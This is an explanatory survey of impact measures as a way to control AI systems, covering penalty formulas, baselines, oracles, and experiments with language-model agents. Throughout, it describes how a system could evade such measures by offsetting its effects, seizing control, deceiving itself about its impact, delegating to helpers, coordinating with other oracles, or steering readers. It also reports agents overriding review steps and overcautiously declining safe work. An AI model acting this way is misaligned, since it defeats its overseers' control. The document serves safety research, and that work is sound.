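Designers who can't say which kinds of influence are legitimate might still be able to limit how much a system changes anything. An impact measure quantifies how much the system changes the world compared with a baseline, such as a world in which nobody ever switched it on. Designers subtract the measured impact from the system's score, so that plans that would transform the world score lower than modest ones. In principle, nobody then has to list the disasters the system should avoid.

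The standard form comes from Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*:

U = u − μR

The system maximises U, which combines u, its score on the task, with R, a penalty for impact weighted by μ. One example task is filtering spam, which a powerful enough system could do by shutting down the internet. A designer could forbid such solutions one at a time, but the list would have to grow with the system's power. If it worked, a penalty on impact would rule them all out at once.

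Armstrong and Levinstein require u to have an upper limit that the system can approach fairly easily. Otherwise, a large enough gain on the task could justify any penalty. Suppose u rises from 0 to 1 as the system makes its first thousand paperclips, and stays at 1 after that. If doing nothing scores 0 and has no penalty, the system will never choose a plan with a penalty μR above 1.

To make the baseline precise, the designers send the signal that switches the system on through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. The penalty compares the future the system predicts given that the signal gets through with the baseline, the future it predicts given that the signal fails. Failure can be rare because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely the condition is. But if the signal failed, the designers would probably try again, and the baseline would then contain the same system, switched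 on a little later. They have to exclude that possibility too.

### Comparing two futures

Every action rearranges atoms, and the differences spread. A useful measure has to ignore nearly all of them and still register the ones that matter. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world with millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a complete set of values for these variables, the penalty is

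R = max |P(V given X) − P(V given not-X)|

where the maximum is over all possible sets of values. Suppose the only variable is whether Shanghai closes up or down, with a probability of 0.5 each if the system is off. A system that shifts these to 0.51 and 0.49 has an R of 0.01. One that seizes the exchange and makes it close up every day has an R of 0.5.

The variables don't need exact definitions. A closing price could be defined as whatever signal arrives on a particular wire, even in a world where the exchange no longer exists. This partly answers Bostrom's worry that a superintelligence might find its programmers' categories mistaken, because the method relies on having many variables, not on defining each one correctly. However, a system that controlled the world could set the variables to any values. Armstrong and Levinstein hope to catch it before it gains that control, which requires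 variables that change while a takeover is happening.

The formula also works poorly when there are many variables. A billion yes-or-no variables have so many combinations that each one is astronomically unlikely, with or without the system. If the system transforms the world but leaves the variables unpredictable, even the largest difference between two such probabilities is close to zero. Adding up the differences over all combinations avoids this, but makes tiny changes look large. If each of a billion independent variables shifts from a 50 per cent chance to 50.01 per cent, the total is already more than 99 per cent of its maximum.

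Someone also has to choose which variables an impact measure tracks. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, repeats Armstrong's example of a system whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact meant the amount of mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. The choice of variables therefore depends on what people care about, which brings back some of the problem that impact measures were supposed to avoid. Naiff and Goel argue that this part of the problem is easier, because people can agree that an event is major while disagreeing about whether it is good, as Gandhi and Hitler would have about the invasion of Poland. Designers could also be cautious and count an action as high-impact if anyone would.

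Another measure in the 2015 paper uses values directly. It takes a large set of utility functions u′, broad enough to include whatever people care about, and a set F of facts about the world, and checks how much difference it makes to know that the system is on:

R = max |E(u′ given S and X) − E(u′ given S and not-X)|

The maximum is over all the utility functions and all collections S of facts from F. Including facts helps to expose gambles. If a system staked a country's wealth on a fair coin, the country's expected wealth might not change, but its expected wealth given how the coin landed would change a great deal. This measure would register a takeover by any method, as long as the takeover mattered to at least one function in the set. But it penalises a great benefit as heavily as a great harm, so it would also deter a system from curing a disease worldwide.

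Armstrong and Levinstein's third approach treats impact as detectability. If no record remains of a nineteenth-century Londoner, that person probably had little effect on the world. Let g be a possible state of the world some decades from now, b the background information, and P the judgement of an ideal reasoner. The system can't carry out the ideal reasoning, so it uses its own expectation E′ of the result:

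R = E′ |P(g given X and b) − P(g given not-X and b)|

An ideal reasoner with all the data might always detect the system, so the paper instead uses the share of the data, picked at random, that the reasoner would need before the evidence favoured one hypothesis by more than ten to one. If the system had rebuilt the world, a tiny sample would be enough. The paper sets R equal to this share, which has the wrong sign for U = u − μR, because an inconspicuous system requires a larger share and would receive a larger penalty. Even with the sign reversed, the measure counts traces without weighing their importance, so a murder that left fewer traces than a new factory would receive a smaller penalty.

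A final option is to compare only the shapes of the two probability distributions, such as how widely each spreads over possible futures. A powerful system with a fixed goal would tend to make the future less varied. But the shape leaves out what the futures contain, so a system might rebuild the world for its own purposes and still produce a distribution with the right shape. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual way to compare distributions, doesn't work here because X is certain in one distribution and impossible in the other, which makes the divergence infinite.

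### Measuring what the system could still do

Later measures, such as relative reachability (Krakovna et al., 2018) and attainable utility preservation (Turner et al., 2020), compare what the system could achieve from the two situations. Naiff and Goel give formulas for both measures.

Let reach(x, y) be the highest expected value of γ^N that the system can obtain, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from state x to state y and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. If y is out of reach, the value is zero. A simple penalty would be 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state, but that treats all irreversible changes as equal. Relative reachability instead averages over all n states of the world:

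penalty = (1/n) × Σ max(reach(b, s) − reach(c, s), 0)

Here c is the current state, b is the baseline state, and the sum is over every state s. The penalty rises with the number of states the system could have reached from b but can't reach from c.

For example, a robot starts in cell A of a grid with A, B and C above D, E and F. It has to reach C, but B contains a vase that breaks if the robot enters. The direct route takes two steps and the detour through the bottom row takes four. There are eleven possible states, five with the vase whole (the robot can be anywhere except B) and six with it broken. If γ is 1, the penalty depends only on which states the robot can reach. It can reach all eleven from the start, but only six after breaking the vase. The direct route therefore has a penalty of 5/11, or about 0.45, and the detour has none.

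With two vases, the simple penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as one breaks, so breaking the other doesn't increase the penalty. Relative reachability still distinguishes one broken vase from two. Leaving aside the robot's position, breaking one vase rules out two of the four possible combinations of whole and broken, and breaking both rules out three.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with a list of auxiliary goals, which designers choose in advance and which can differ from the real task. Let Q_i(a) be the best expected discounted score on goal i after action a. The penalty for action a is

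Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)| / Σ |Q_i(nothing)|

Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals, reaching E and reaching E with the vase whole, each worth 1 point on arrival. With γ at 0.9, waiting one step and then walking to E takes three steps, so both goals are worth 0.9³, or 0.729. If the robot moves into B, reaching E is worth 0.81 and reaching it with the vase whole is worth nothing. The penalty is (0.081 + 0.729) / 1.458, or about 0.56. If it moves down to D, both goals are worth 0.81 and the penalty is about 0.11.

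The harmless move has a small penalty because it brings both goals closer. Attainable utility preservation counts gains in ability as well as losses, which should discourage a system from acquiring power, since power makes most goals easier. Relative reachability counts only losses, and as Naiff and Goel point out, a system with enough power could make drastic changes and still keep its options open.

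### Choosing a baseline

Either of these measures can use any of three baselines, and each baseline gives the system a different bad incentive.

| Baseline | What the system compares the world with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the system began | It has a reason to undo other people's changes |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the system had never acted | It has a reason to undo its own useful work |
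| Stepwise inaction | What would happen if the system did nothing from now on | It has no reason to repair earlier damage |

With the starting-state baseline, a robot has an incentive to put a vase back whenever somebody moves it. The inaction baseline doesn't penalize changes that would have happened anyway, but it encourages offsetting, in which a system acts to cancel the consequences of its own work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for catching a falling vase that would have broken if the robot had done nothing. If the measure counts every difference from that outcome, the robot can collect its reward and then reduce the penalty by smashing the vase.

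Stepwise inaction removes this incentive, because once the robot has caught the vase, doing nothing leaves it whole. But doing nothing isn't always safe. In Naiff and Goel's example, a self-driving car entering a bend will crash if it does nothing, so steering as usual counts as a large impact. Stepwise inaction can also miss delayed effects. Lighting a long fuse changes little at first, and by the time of the explosion the burning fuse is part of the baseline. The system therefore has to simulate what would follow if it lit the fuse and then did nothing, and compare that with doing nothing from the start.

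Some offsetting is desirable. A robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it afterwards. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the system chooses a plan for a limited period and compares it with inaction over the same period. The robot would still have a reason to close the door, but not to reverse a change made years ago that people have come to rely on. They also describe a method that penalizes the system at each step for moving further from the baseline and subtracts from the penalty when it moves back. With discounting, these amounts add up to a quantity that depends only on the final state, so temporary damage adds no penalty if the system repairs it in time.

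### When every action has a large impact

Armstrong and Levinstein suspect that low impact may often be incompatible with doing anything useful. The mere news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. If the system can predict such effects, the penalty may saturate, so that even a modest action is penalized almost as much as a drastic one. The following invented figures show why saturation matters.

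| Plan | Task score u | R if the measure separates the plans | R if the measure saturates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do the task modestly | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Take over the world | 1 | 10 | 10 |

If the measure separates the plans, the modest one has the highest U when μ is between about 0.06 and 0.5. If the measure saturates, the modest plan scores 0.5 − 10μ and the takeover scores 1 − 10μ, so the takeover scores higher for every μ. The system then does nothing when μ is above 0.1 and takes over when it is below 0.1.

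Designers could set μ by starting with a very high value and lowering it until the system does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that they might lower it a million times without any effect, and the next reduction might take them straight past the safe range. When the penalty saturates, no safe range exists. Naiff and Goel add that people may not notice when μ is too low, because the system may foresee long-term effects that people don't.

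Any measure of what actually happens would rate almost any action as high-impact, because tiny causes have enormous effects in chaotic processes. In one of the 2015 paper's examples, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots and not biscuits, and Alice wins by that vote. Nobody would call the AI high-impact for this, since countless other small things could have changed the result. The proposed solution is to measure only what the system can predict in advance. If it can't predict which candidate the choice of apricots favours, it assigns the same probabilities to the election results with or without them.

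The order of the calculation matters. Suppose a system expects its activity to change where hurricanes strike but can't predict where they will strike. If it estimates the probability of a hurricane in Florida given X, then given not-X, and subtracts, it gets zero. If it estimates how different the two actual futures will be, it gets a large number. The detectability formula is closer to the second calculation, because it averages the differences that an ideal reasoner would find, and such a reasoner might be able to trace the activity's effect on hurricanes.

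Relying on the system's own predictions has two drawbacks. A more capable system can trace more of its effects through chaotic processes, which makes saturation more likely. The system could also lower its penalty by making itself believe that its actions have little effect. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to do this is even stronger than the usual one to tamper with a reward signal, because the false belief would free the system to pursue its goals in the real world. They found little research on the problem.

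### Offsetting, and the option of doing nothing

In 2012, Yudkowsky objected to an early version of the many-variables measure. He predicted that the system would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the system. Giving some variables more weight than others wouldn't help. A system with a huge penalty to minimise has a reason to acquire as much control as it can, which is what the penalty was supposed to prevent.

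The reply was that the system can always do nothing. If u lies between 0 and 1 and inaction has no penalty, the system won't take any action with a penalty above 1. The designers therefore need a measure that reliably gives large-scale nanotechnology a penalty above 1 and gives some useful action a smaller one. The measure doesn't have to be perfect, and adding a penalty doesn't automatically make the system power-hungry.

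But the reply holds only if inaction carries no penalty, which isn't true for every baseline. If the baseline is a world in which the system was never on, an idle machine already differs from it, because its circuits give off heat and its owners wonder why it does nothing. If those differences carry a large penalty, the system may be able to reduce it by acting. For this reason, Armstrong and Levinstein would keep the machine in a sealed box, so that people don't notice it is running and its mere existence changes as little as possible.

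If the designers instead choose a "null action" as the baseline, inaction carries no penalty by definition. Yudkowsky answered that the system would then always take the null action and put its effort into whatever the definition didn't specify, such as the timing of a display or the electromagnetic radiation from its circuits. His critic thought that such physical side effects would be lost in random noise. This seems right only for effects that the system can't predict.

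### Systems that leave one another out of the count

Armstrong and Levinstein also looked for ways to get large benefits from low-impact systems. One way is to exempt the system's output from the penalty, which matters most when the output is an answer. Another uses two systems. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact system would not aim the laser, because saving the Earth is an enormous impact. So they assign one coordinate to a system, Alice, and the other to a second system, Bob. Each system's goal covers only the case in which the other is off. In that case the laser would miss, so each system calculates that its own impact is close to zero. Both systems are actually on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

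They argue that this arrangement still prevents harm, because Alice would count escaping, or hiding something dangerous in her coordinate, as a large impact. This argument covers only harm that one system can cause alone. If one system closes a dam's overflow channel and another fills the reservoir, each can correctly report that its action would be harmless without the other's.

The arrangement also fails if the systems can observe each other. If a robot's goal assumes that its partner is off, the robot has no sensible way to proceed when it meets the partner in a corridor. It might instead learn a general concept of low impact that still applies when the partner is on. But "nothing happens if the partner is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also counts as low impact in every case the robot was built to consider. Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to rule out such artificial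 concepts.

A system could also get around some impact measures by building another system. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure only what the original system can do, not what anything it has built can do. Naiff and Goel report that a 2020 analysis by Armstrong found that a system can use a helper to get around a limit on gaining abilities, but not a requirement to keep existing ones. A system under attainable utility preservation could therefore remain weak while an independent helper became powerful. The many-variables measure avoids this problem because it counts changes in the world regardless of who makes them. Naiff and Goel note that persuading a human to help would work as well as building a machine.

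### Penalties on language-model agents

For years, researchers tested these measures mainly in small simulated worlds. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) says they are limited to relatively simple settings such as grid worlds because they require states that an observer can define and see. He proposes limiting how many steps an AI agent can take on its own, since an observer can see the agent's actions even when it can't see their effects.

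Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language models. They replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be weaker models or any other program that gives an action a score. If q_i(a) is overseer i's score for action a, and a₀ is a cautious default action, the penalty is

Δ(a) = Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|

and the agent takes the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), where U(a) is its own score for the action. The overseers don't have to agree on what is good. They only have to score a risky action differently from the default.

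The weight λ plays the role of μ, but it changes after every step:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is between 0 and 1 and records how bad the action turned out to be, α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.10 and η is 0.1, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. It takes nine harmless actions to cancel one harmful action, so λ settles only when about one action in ten does harm. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n steps is at most

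α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

where λ₀ is the starting weight and L is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. If L is 1, λ₀ is 0 and the other numbers are as before, this guarantees a rate below 21 per cent after 100 steps and about 11 per cent after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen.

They tested the method on text-based adventure games from a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, which records ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each judging one ethical dimension. The default was the available action with the fewest violations. The results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps, were:

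| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

In this game, the agent lost no reward under the loosest target. In another game, a 10 per cent target cut violations from 30 to 8.2 per cent, but the agent lost about a quarter of its reward. In a code-review test, weaker models kept the rate of accepted bad changes close to the target even though researchers had told the stronger agent to misbehave in some cases.

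Overman and Bayati also compared their adaptive method with attainable utility preservation at a fixed weight. An agent had to cross a grid of 10 by 12 cells without harming eight species, which were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. On a sample run of 70 steps in summer, the fixed-weight agent did more harm than the adaptive one (88 against 61) and spent longer standing still. In winter it did less harm (19 against 55) but visited only 19 cells, compared with 36. The adaptive agent's total harm over the two seasons was slightly higher, so the sample runs don't show that it is safer overall. Over longer runs, the adaptive agent earned more reward (70 against 62) at almost the same violation rate.

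The calibration solves the problem of choosing the weight, but it gives up the original aim of not having to say what is bad. It needs a report after each step on whether the action did harm, and in the games another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided this using a list of 13 kinds of violation. The guarantee also requires a default action that never does harm. Controlling a long-run rate is a poor defence against very rare catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge, because an agent can't learn from a takeover and be more careful next time.

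A penalty can also work as a rule that the agent reads. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) put two language-model agents in a shared code repository. Each had its own task and files, and was supposed to send changes to anyone else's files through a reviewer. When the reviewer became unavailable, an agent often made the change itself as a favour to the other. In "trap" tasks, the obvious change broke software belonging to absent teams, although a safe alternative always existed.

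The agents earned 10 points for every test their work passed. In the penalty condition, both also lost 10 points for every failed test belonging to an absent team. Each condition had 20 runs of 10 trap tasks, all using GPT-6-Luna. With the penalty, the share of tasks in which an agent did a favour fell from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the share of those favours that did harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. Over the 200 tasks in each condition, harmful favours fell from 68 to 34, while safe favours rose from 87 to 107.

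The penalty made some agents more careful and others just less helpful. In one task, an agent without the penalty raised a page-size limit for every service in the repository. With the penalty, it added a separate setting for the service that needed the change. In another task, an agent that had made a safe change without the penalty left the file alone under it, saying only that it had no objection to the change.

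This is weak evidence for impact measures in general. The penalty covered only harms that the researchers had already written tests for, so a change that broke something untested would not have been penalised. The agents also received a running record of their penalties, and that information may have mattered as much as the lost points. When Choudhury and colleagues dropped the penalty and instead told the agents which earlier changes had broken which tests, only 20.7 per cent of favours did harm, and the share of tasks with a favour rose to 87 per cent. In a separate comparison that mixed trap and harmless tasks, simply telling agents not to make changes their own task didn't need stopped all favours, including harmless ones.

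## What happens when an impact measure is applied to an answer

A good answer to an important question can change the world a great deal, and an impact penalty counts all of that change against the answer. A heavy penalty leaves the oracle with no incentive to answer important questions, while a penalty light enough to allow useful answers may not restrain anything else. Some researchers had hoped that an impact measure would separate an oracle that gives people true and important information from one that heavily optimises the world in the process.

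In the 2012 debate over the many-variables measure, a commenter showed that even a one-word answer can cause the problem. In the commenter's story, researchers ask a low-impact oracle whether a certain Turing machine, an idealised computer with a fixed program, ever halts. The oracle can print only YES or NO. It works out that the machine does halt, which proves a theorem. The theorem would lead to a new result in applied physics and then to a new way of producing energy, though nobody has noticed this yet. Every likely future after a YES is therefore very different from the baseline. A false NO could also have large consequences, and refusing to answer might be worse, because the researchers would learn that the answer was important. The oracle has to keep its impact to a minimum, and the story ends with an explosion.

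Yudkowsky said he would have made the same point with a smaller accident. In his version, the oracle's answer happens to make a researcher break up with a partner. The oracle's only job was to answer a question, but it goes to enormous lengths to offset the effect of its answer by reuniting the couple.

One reply was that designers can at least avoid penalising silence by using as the baseline a world in which a random fault has deleted the oracle's output. If the oracle prints nothing, people see the same blank screen as in the baseline, so there is no difference to penalise. The oracle no longer needs to blow anything up, but it also has no reason to print YES.

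### Why no penalty weight may be safe

An example with invented figures shows how the penalty affects a useful answer. During an epidemic, a sealed machine names one of two treatments, A or B, and health officials use it. If the oracle inside the machine is on, it names B, and the epidemic ends with a probability of 0.9. If the oracle is off, a random device in the machine names A or B with equal probability. The officials can't tell whether the oracle or the device produced the message, so they follow it either way. With the oracle off, the probability that the epidemic ends is therefore 0.9 if the device names B and 0.1 if it names A, or 0.5 on average.

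If the end of the epidemic is the only variable, the plain penalty for naming B is |0.9 − 0.5| = 0.4. If the oracle had named A and prolonged the epidemic, the penalty would also have been |0.1 − 0.5| = 0.4, because it depends on the size of the change, not on whether the change is good or bad.

Suppose the task score u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for silence, and that officials choose at random if the oracle prints nothing. The oracle could also name B in language so dense and heavily qualified that most officials ignore it, and the epidemic then ends with probability only 0.6.

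| Answer | Task score u | Impact R | Total score u − μR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear "B" | 1 | 0.4 | 1 − 0.4μ |
| Obscure "B" | 1 | 0.1 | 1 − 0.1μ |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The obscure answer scores higher than the clear one for every positive μ, and when μ is above 10, silence scores higher than both. The oracle gives the clear answer only when μ is zero, which removes the penalty.

Designers could also reward clarity. If the obscure answer scored only 0.8 on the task, the clear one would have the higher total for any μ below about 0.67. But at that weight, an answer that moves the probability from 0.5 to 0 loses only a third of a point. If the task score came from users' ratings, a disastrous answer that pleased them enough could easily offset that penalty.

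More generally, an answer scores better than silence when μ is less than u/R. A safe weight exists only if every answer people would want has a higher u/R than every answer they wouldn't. The definition of R doesn't guarantee this, and the most valuable answers tend to have a large R. The saturated penalty that Armstrong and Levinstein feared is the extreme case, in which R is equally large for everything the oracle might print. *Reduced impact AI*, an earlier forum post about the same approach, concedes that most weights produce either a system that ignores the penalty or "a complicated way of doing nothing".

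Penalising an oracle's impact can also lead it to steer. The oracle selects the obscure answer because of how officials will react, so by the selection test it is steering, even though it steers them back towards the baseline. An oracle scored only by comparing its answer with a compound's boiling point has no reason to predict what its readers will do. An impact penalty gives it a reason, because its score then depends on their behaviour.

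### Leaving the message out of the count

Armstrong and Levinstein point out that designers want low impact only as a way to avoid bad impact, which they can't define in advance. Designers can often define the benefit they hope for much more precisely, so they can make a specific exception for it, and for an oracle the obvious exception is the answer.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who argued against Yudkowsky in the 2012 debate, had suggested using timing to exempt the answer from the penalty. The oracle gets thirty minutes to store its answer in one part of the machine's memory. The operators then destroy everything else in the box, wait until an hour has passed and read the answer. The penalty covers only changes outside the box during that hour, before anyone reads the answer, so the oracle would be penalised for breaking out but not for answering. Christiano described this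 as a formal version of "stay in the box". He was very sceptical that anyone could stop the oracle from choosing a harmful answer.

Armstrong and Levinstein make the exception through conditional probabilities. If O is the message, the penalty becomes

R = max |P(V given X and O) − P(V given not-X and O)|

where X again means that the oracle is on, and V is a set of values for the variables that describe the world. The formula compares two futures that contain the same message. In one, the oracle wrote it, and in the other, the oracle was off and the message came from somewhere else. A coherent message is normally strong evidence that the oracle is on. The formula sets that evidence aside and asks whether anything else in the world would reveal it.

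In the epidemic example, the probability that the epidemic ends is 0.9 if the oracle is on and the message is "B". It is also 0.9 if the oracle is off and the random device prints "B". The penalty is |0.9 − 0.9| = 0, so the oracle can give the useful answer freely.

The oracle can also give any other answer without penalty. If it names A, the epidemic ends with a probability of 0.1, the same as when the device names A. Suppose the oracle instead says, "Use B, and trust nobody who questions this, because they are hiding deaths." This message ends the epidemic and destroys public trust in doctors for a generation. The penalty is still zero, because the same words would have had the same effects if the device had printed them by chance.

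With the exemption, the impact measure still restrains what the oracle does by means other than its answer. If the oracle prints "B" and also tampers with hospital computers to speed up deliveries, raising the probability to 0.97, the penalty is |0.97 − 0.9| = 0.07. The penalty would also count a plan to take over the world's computers to check the answer. The exemption is therefore a possible remedy for the danger that an oracle will search for better means of answering. But when the oracle sends a message and does nothing else, R is always zero, so the total score u − μR is just u. The oracle then chooses among messages exactly as it would without an impact measure, and whether it informs or steers depends entirely on the task score.

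For the penalty to be zero, officials must also react to "B" in the same way whatever produced it. If they found out afterwards that the oracle had been off, they might abandon the treatment, and the two futures would differ. The sealed box prevents this by hiding whether the oracle is on. *Reduced impact AI* distinguishes the effect of a message's content from the effect of confirming that a working AI exists. If people could safely film the oracle at work, which the post says they can't, designers could exempt the camera feed as well. The penalty would then ignore anything people learned from the film.

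The random device must be able to print anything the oracle might print, since otherwise the second probability is undefined. This is easy with two permitted answers. For free text, the post uses the example of an excited gas whose random fluctuations type out the characters. With 27 possible characters, the gas would produce a given 20-character message about once in 4 × 10²⁸ attempts. The conditional probability is still defined for an event that rare, but Daniel Dewey, another researcher, noticed a different problem. Anyone who received a sensible message and knew that the usual signal had failed would not believe the gas had produced it. They would conclude that something else, perhaps a stray cosmic ray, had switched the oracle on. The measure would then compare two worlds that both contained an active oracle. The post therefore specifies that in the second world the gas itself produced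 the message.

A reader raised another problem, which is that even if the gas produced the text, something might have been controlling the gas. The longer and more sensible the text, the more likely that explanation becomes. Designers might therefore have to keep messages short for the comparison to work, apart from any concern about what a long message could do to its readers.

The post's author describes the result as a "no back channels" AI, not really a reduced-impact one. The discussion beneath *Reduced impact AI* shows how much this leaves to other safeguards. In the post's main example, people ask an AI for the coordinates to aim a laser at a comet. One reader suggested that the AI might aim it so that the comet broke up and a fragment destroyed a city. The author answered that an AI with the goal of saving everyone would gain nothing from this. Another reader replied that people can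 argue lucidly for destroying a city for the good of humanity. The penalty has no bearing on this disagreement, which is about the AI's goal. Elsewhere in the discussion, the author accepted that the output channel is dangerous and that designers need other ways to control it.

Limiting the message to two coordinates would help, but another reader doubted that every question has a safe range of outputs. Coordinates might be enough to aim an existing laser. But if people need to know how to build a laser on the moon and aim it within twelve months, the allowed outputs have to include detailed plans, which could contain almost anything. Splitting the question among several AIs might not help, since they could coordinate their partial answers to form one dangerous plan.

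*Reduced impact AI* also suggests applying a smaller penalty to the message instead of no penalty. This brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. In the epidemic example, "A" and "B" would still receive equal penalties, and the obscure answer would still receive a lower penalty than the clear one.

### Comparing the oracle with a lucky adviser

A coherent message would also be unsurprising if the box held another adviser who writes the message when the oracle is off. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a human, a chatbot, or a whole brain emulation, which is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain. The oracle can then keep its impact low without any exemption, but only by imitating the adviser perfectly, and people could have asked the adviser instead.

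To get more out of the oracle, the designers condition the impact measure on success. In *The AI, the best human advisor*, the goal is to make ten million dollars within a year. A brain emulation has the equivalent of three weeks to think, and its advice works one time in a thousand. The AI's advice almost always works, so a success raises the odds that the AI was on by a factor of about a thousand. The designers tell the AI to ignore this evidence, but the future must otherwise look like one in which the emulation gave the advice and got lucky. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes an outcome likely that people might have achieved without it.

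The designers define success by an announcement, such as "the AI's advice was good", because an announcement is easier to define than wealth. An oracle that aimed to bring about the announcement would be dangerous, since it could bribe or deceive whoever makes it. The designers instead use the announcement only to choose which futures to compare. When the oracle is off, nothing is manipulating the announcement, so it is a reasonable sign of success. The low-impact requirement then keeps the world with the oracle on close to the world where it is off and the announcement is made.

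Unlike the message exemption, this method can penalise an answer's effects. In the epidemic example, the message that ended the epidemic and destroyed trust in doctors would now receive a large penalty, provided that trust is among the measured variables. The random device would almost never have printed that message, so in most futures where it ended the epidemic by luck, people would still trust their doctors.

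The method allows more harm when success is rarer. Suppose a human adviser's suggestions make the money one time in 1,000, and make the money and also crash the market one time in 100,000. Then one in a hundred successful suggestions causes a crash, and an oracle could cause crashes at that rate without any penalty. If success were ten times rarer and profitable crashes were just as common, the rate would be one in ten. One reader described the probability of success as a dial that trades effectiveness against risk, and warned that the best human advice might work by causing a market crash or a civil war. Armstrong would use the method only for successes with a probability above 1 in 10,000. He also cautions that a very ambitious goal gives the AI room to hide other effects inside the intended one.

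Armstrong (2015), in *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs*, dropped the brain emulation and proposed comparing the AI with the "luckiest chatbot". A chatbot trained on financial news could give short investment advice. For some questions, a random choice from a list of options would be enough. If the AI has to pick which of a thousand stocks will perform best in the coming year, a random pick succeeds one time in a thousand, so the designers know the base rate exactly.

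That base rate is exact only if naming a stock doesn't affect its price. Suppose a tiny company's shares would perform best if the oracle named them, because readers would rush to buy, and that otherwise the best performer would be a large firm whose business is improving. A random pick can now succeed by naming either company, and if it succeeds, each is equally likely to be the one it named. If the measure tracks which stock wins, the oracle gets a penalty of 0.5 whichever of the two it names. The penalty therefore gives it no reason to prefer the pick that would have been right anyway over the one that comes true because people read it.

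Christiano thought the whole arrangement too indirect. In a comment on Armstrong's post, he proposed dividing the oracle's uses at random into five cases:

| Share of uses | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1% | Nobody runs the AI |
| 1% | The AI runs, and the operators shred its output |
| 1% | The AI and a human each write an answer, an evaluator sees the AI's, and the operators shred both |
| 1% | The same, except that the evaluator sees the human's answer |
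| 96% | People use the AI's answer as intended |

The AI receives one penalty, which discourages side effects, if a hypothetical observer could tell from the state of the world whether the AI had run in the first two cases. It receives another if the evaluator can tell its answer from the human's, which discourages answers that no human would give. The scheme doesn't require anyone to sit in a box or the answers to come from a list. Christiano was not optimistic about the penalty for side effects. The other penalty judges an answer by whether it resembles a human's, so it isn't an impact measure. It could also allow manipulative answers, since humans mislead and manipulate one another.

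### Dividing an answer between two oracles

Armstrong disliked the exemption for messages, which *High impact from low impact* says "feels like cheating". The paper instead offers the asteroid case, in which Alice and Bob each supply one of the laser's coordinates, assuming that the other's will be wrong.

Most answers don't come in two halves, but a reader found a way to split even a yes-or-no answer. The designers pick a hard question that has no practical importance and whose answer people consider equally likely to be yes or no. Bob answers this question, printing 1 for yes and 0 for no. Alice works out the answers to both this question and the real one, and prints 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Either digit alone looks like the result of a coin toss. Someone with both digits can recover the real answer, because Bob's digit gives the answer to the unimportant question and Alice's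 shows whether the real answer is the same.

Under this design, unlike the message exemption, Alice has nothing to gain by choosing her digit for its effect on readers, because she expects it to tell nobody anything. This advantage comes from her assumption about Bob, and would remain if the designers removed the impact penalty but rewarded her only for accuracy. Readers of the original post asked why anyone needs two systems, since designers who can make an AI act on a false assumption could give a single AI a more convenient one. Armstrong replied that "deflect the asteroid without undue impact" is hard to define but a false belief is much easier, and that the combination achieves the goal without anyone having to define it.

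The false assumption can also hide harm. Alice assumes that Bob's coordinate is wrong and the asteroid hits the Earth, so her calculations leave out any damage that would appear only after the collision. One reader imagined her starting a Ponzi scheme to buy more computers, and selling it only to people who wouldn't want their money back before the asteroid arrived. In her calculations, the scheme does no harm that the asteroid wouldn't have done anyway. In reality, the laser works, and the investors survive but lose their savings. The design is safe only if the disaster people want to avert would not also wipe out the evidence of other disasters.

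*High impact from low impact continued* treats the limits of such conditional goals as a critical flaw, since Alice could build a robot that supplies the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if he is on. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), doubted that the example needs a low-impact AI. If people have a complete mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can ask an oracle that only does mathematics. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, it might find a coordinate that counts as correct but affects the world in a way the designers didn't foresee.

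### Deciding which consequences to permit

All these constructions allow some consequences of an answer and try to prevent others. Arbital illustrates why that line is hard to draw with an AI told to paint every car pink. People should be able to notice that their cars are pink and get whatever benefit the order was meant to bring, so the designers might exempt everything that follows from the cars being pink. But if the paint contains self-replicating machines, the exemption covers those too. Separating the two consequences depends on which one people approve of, and impact measures were supposed to make that kind of value judgement unnecessary.

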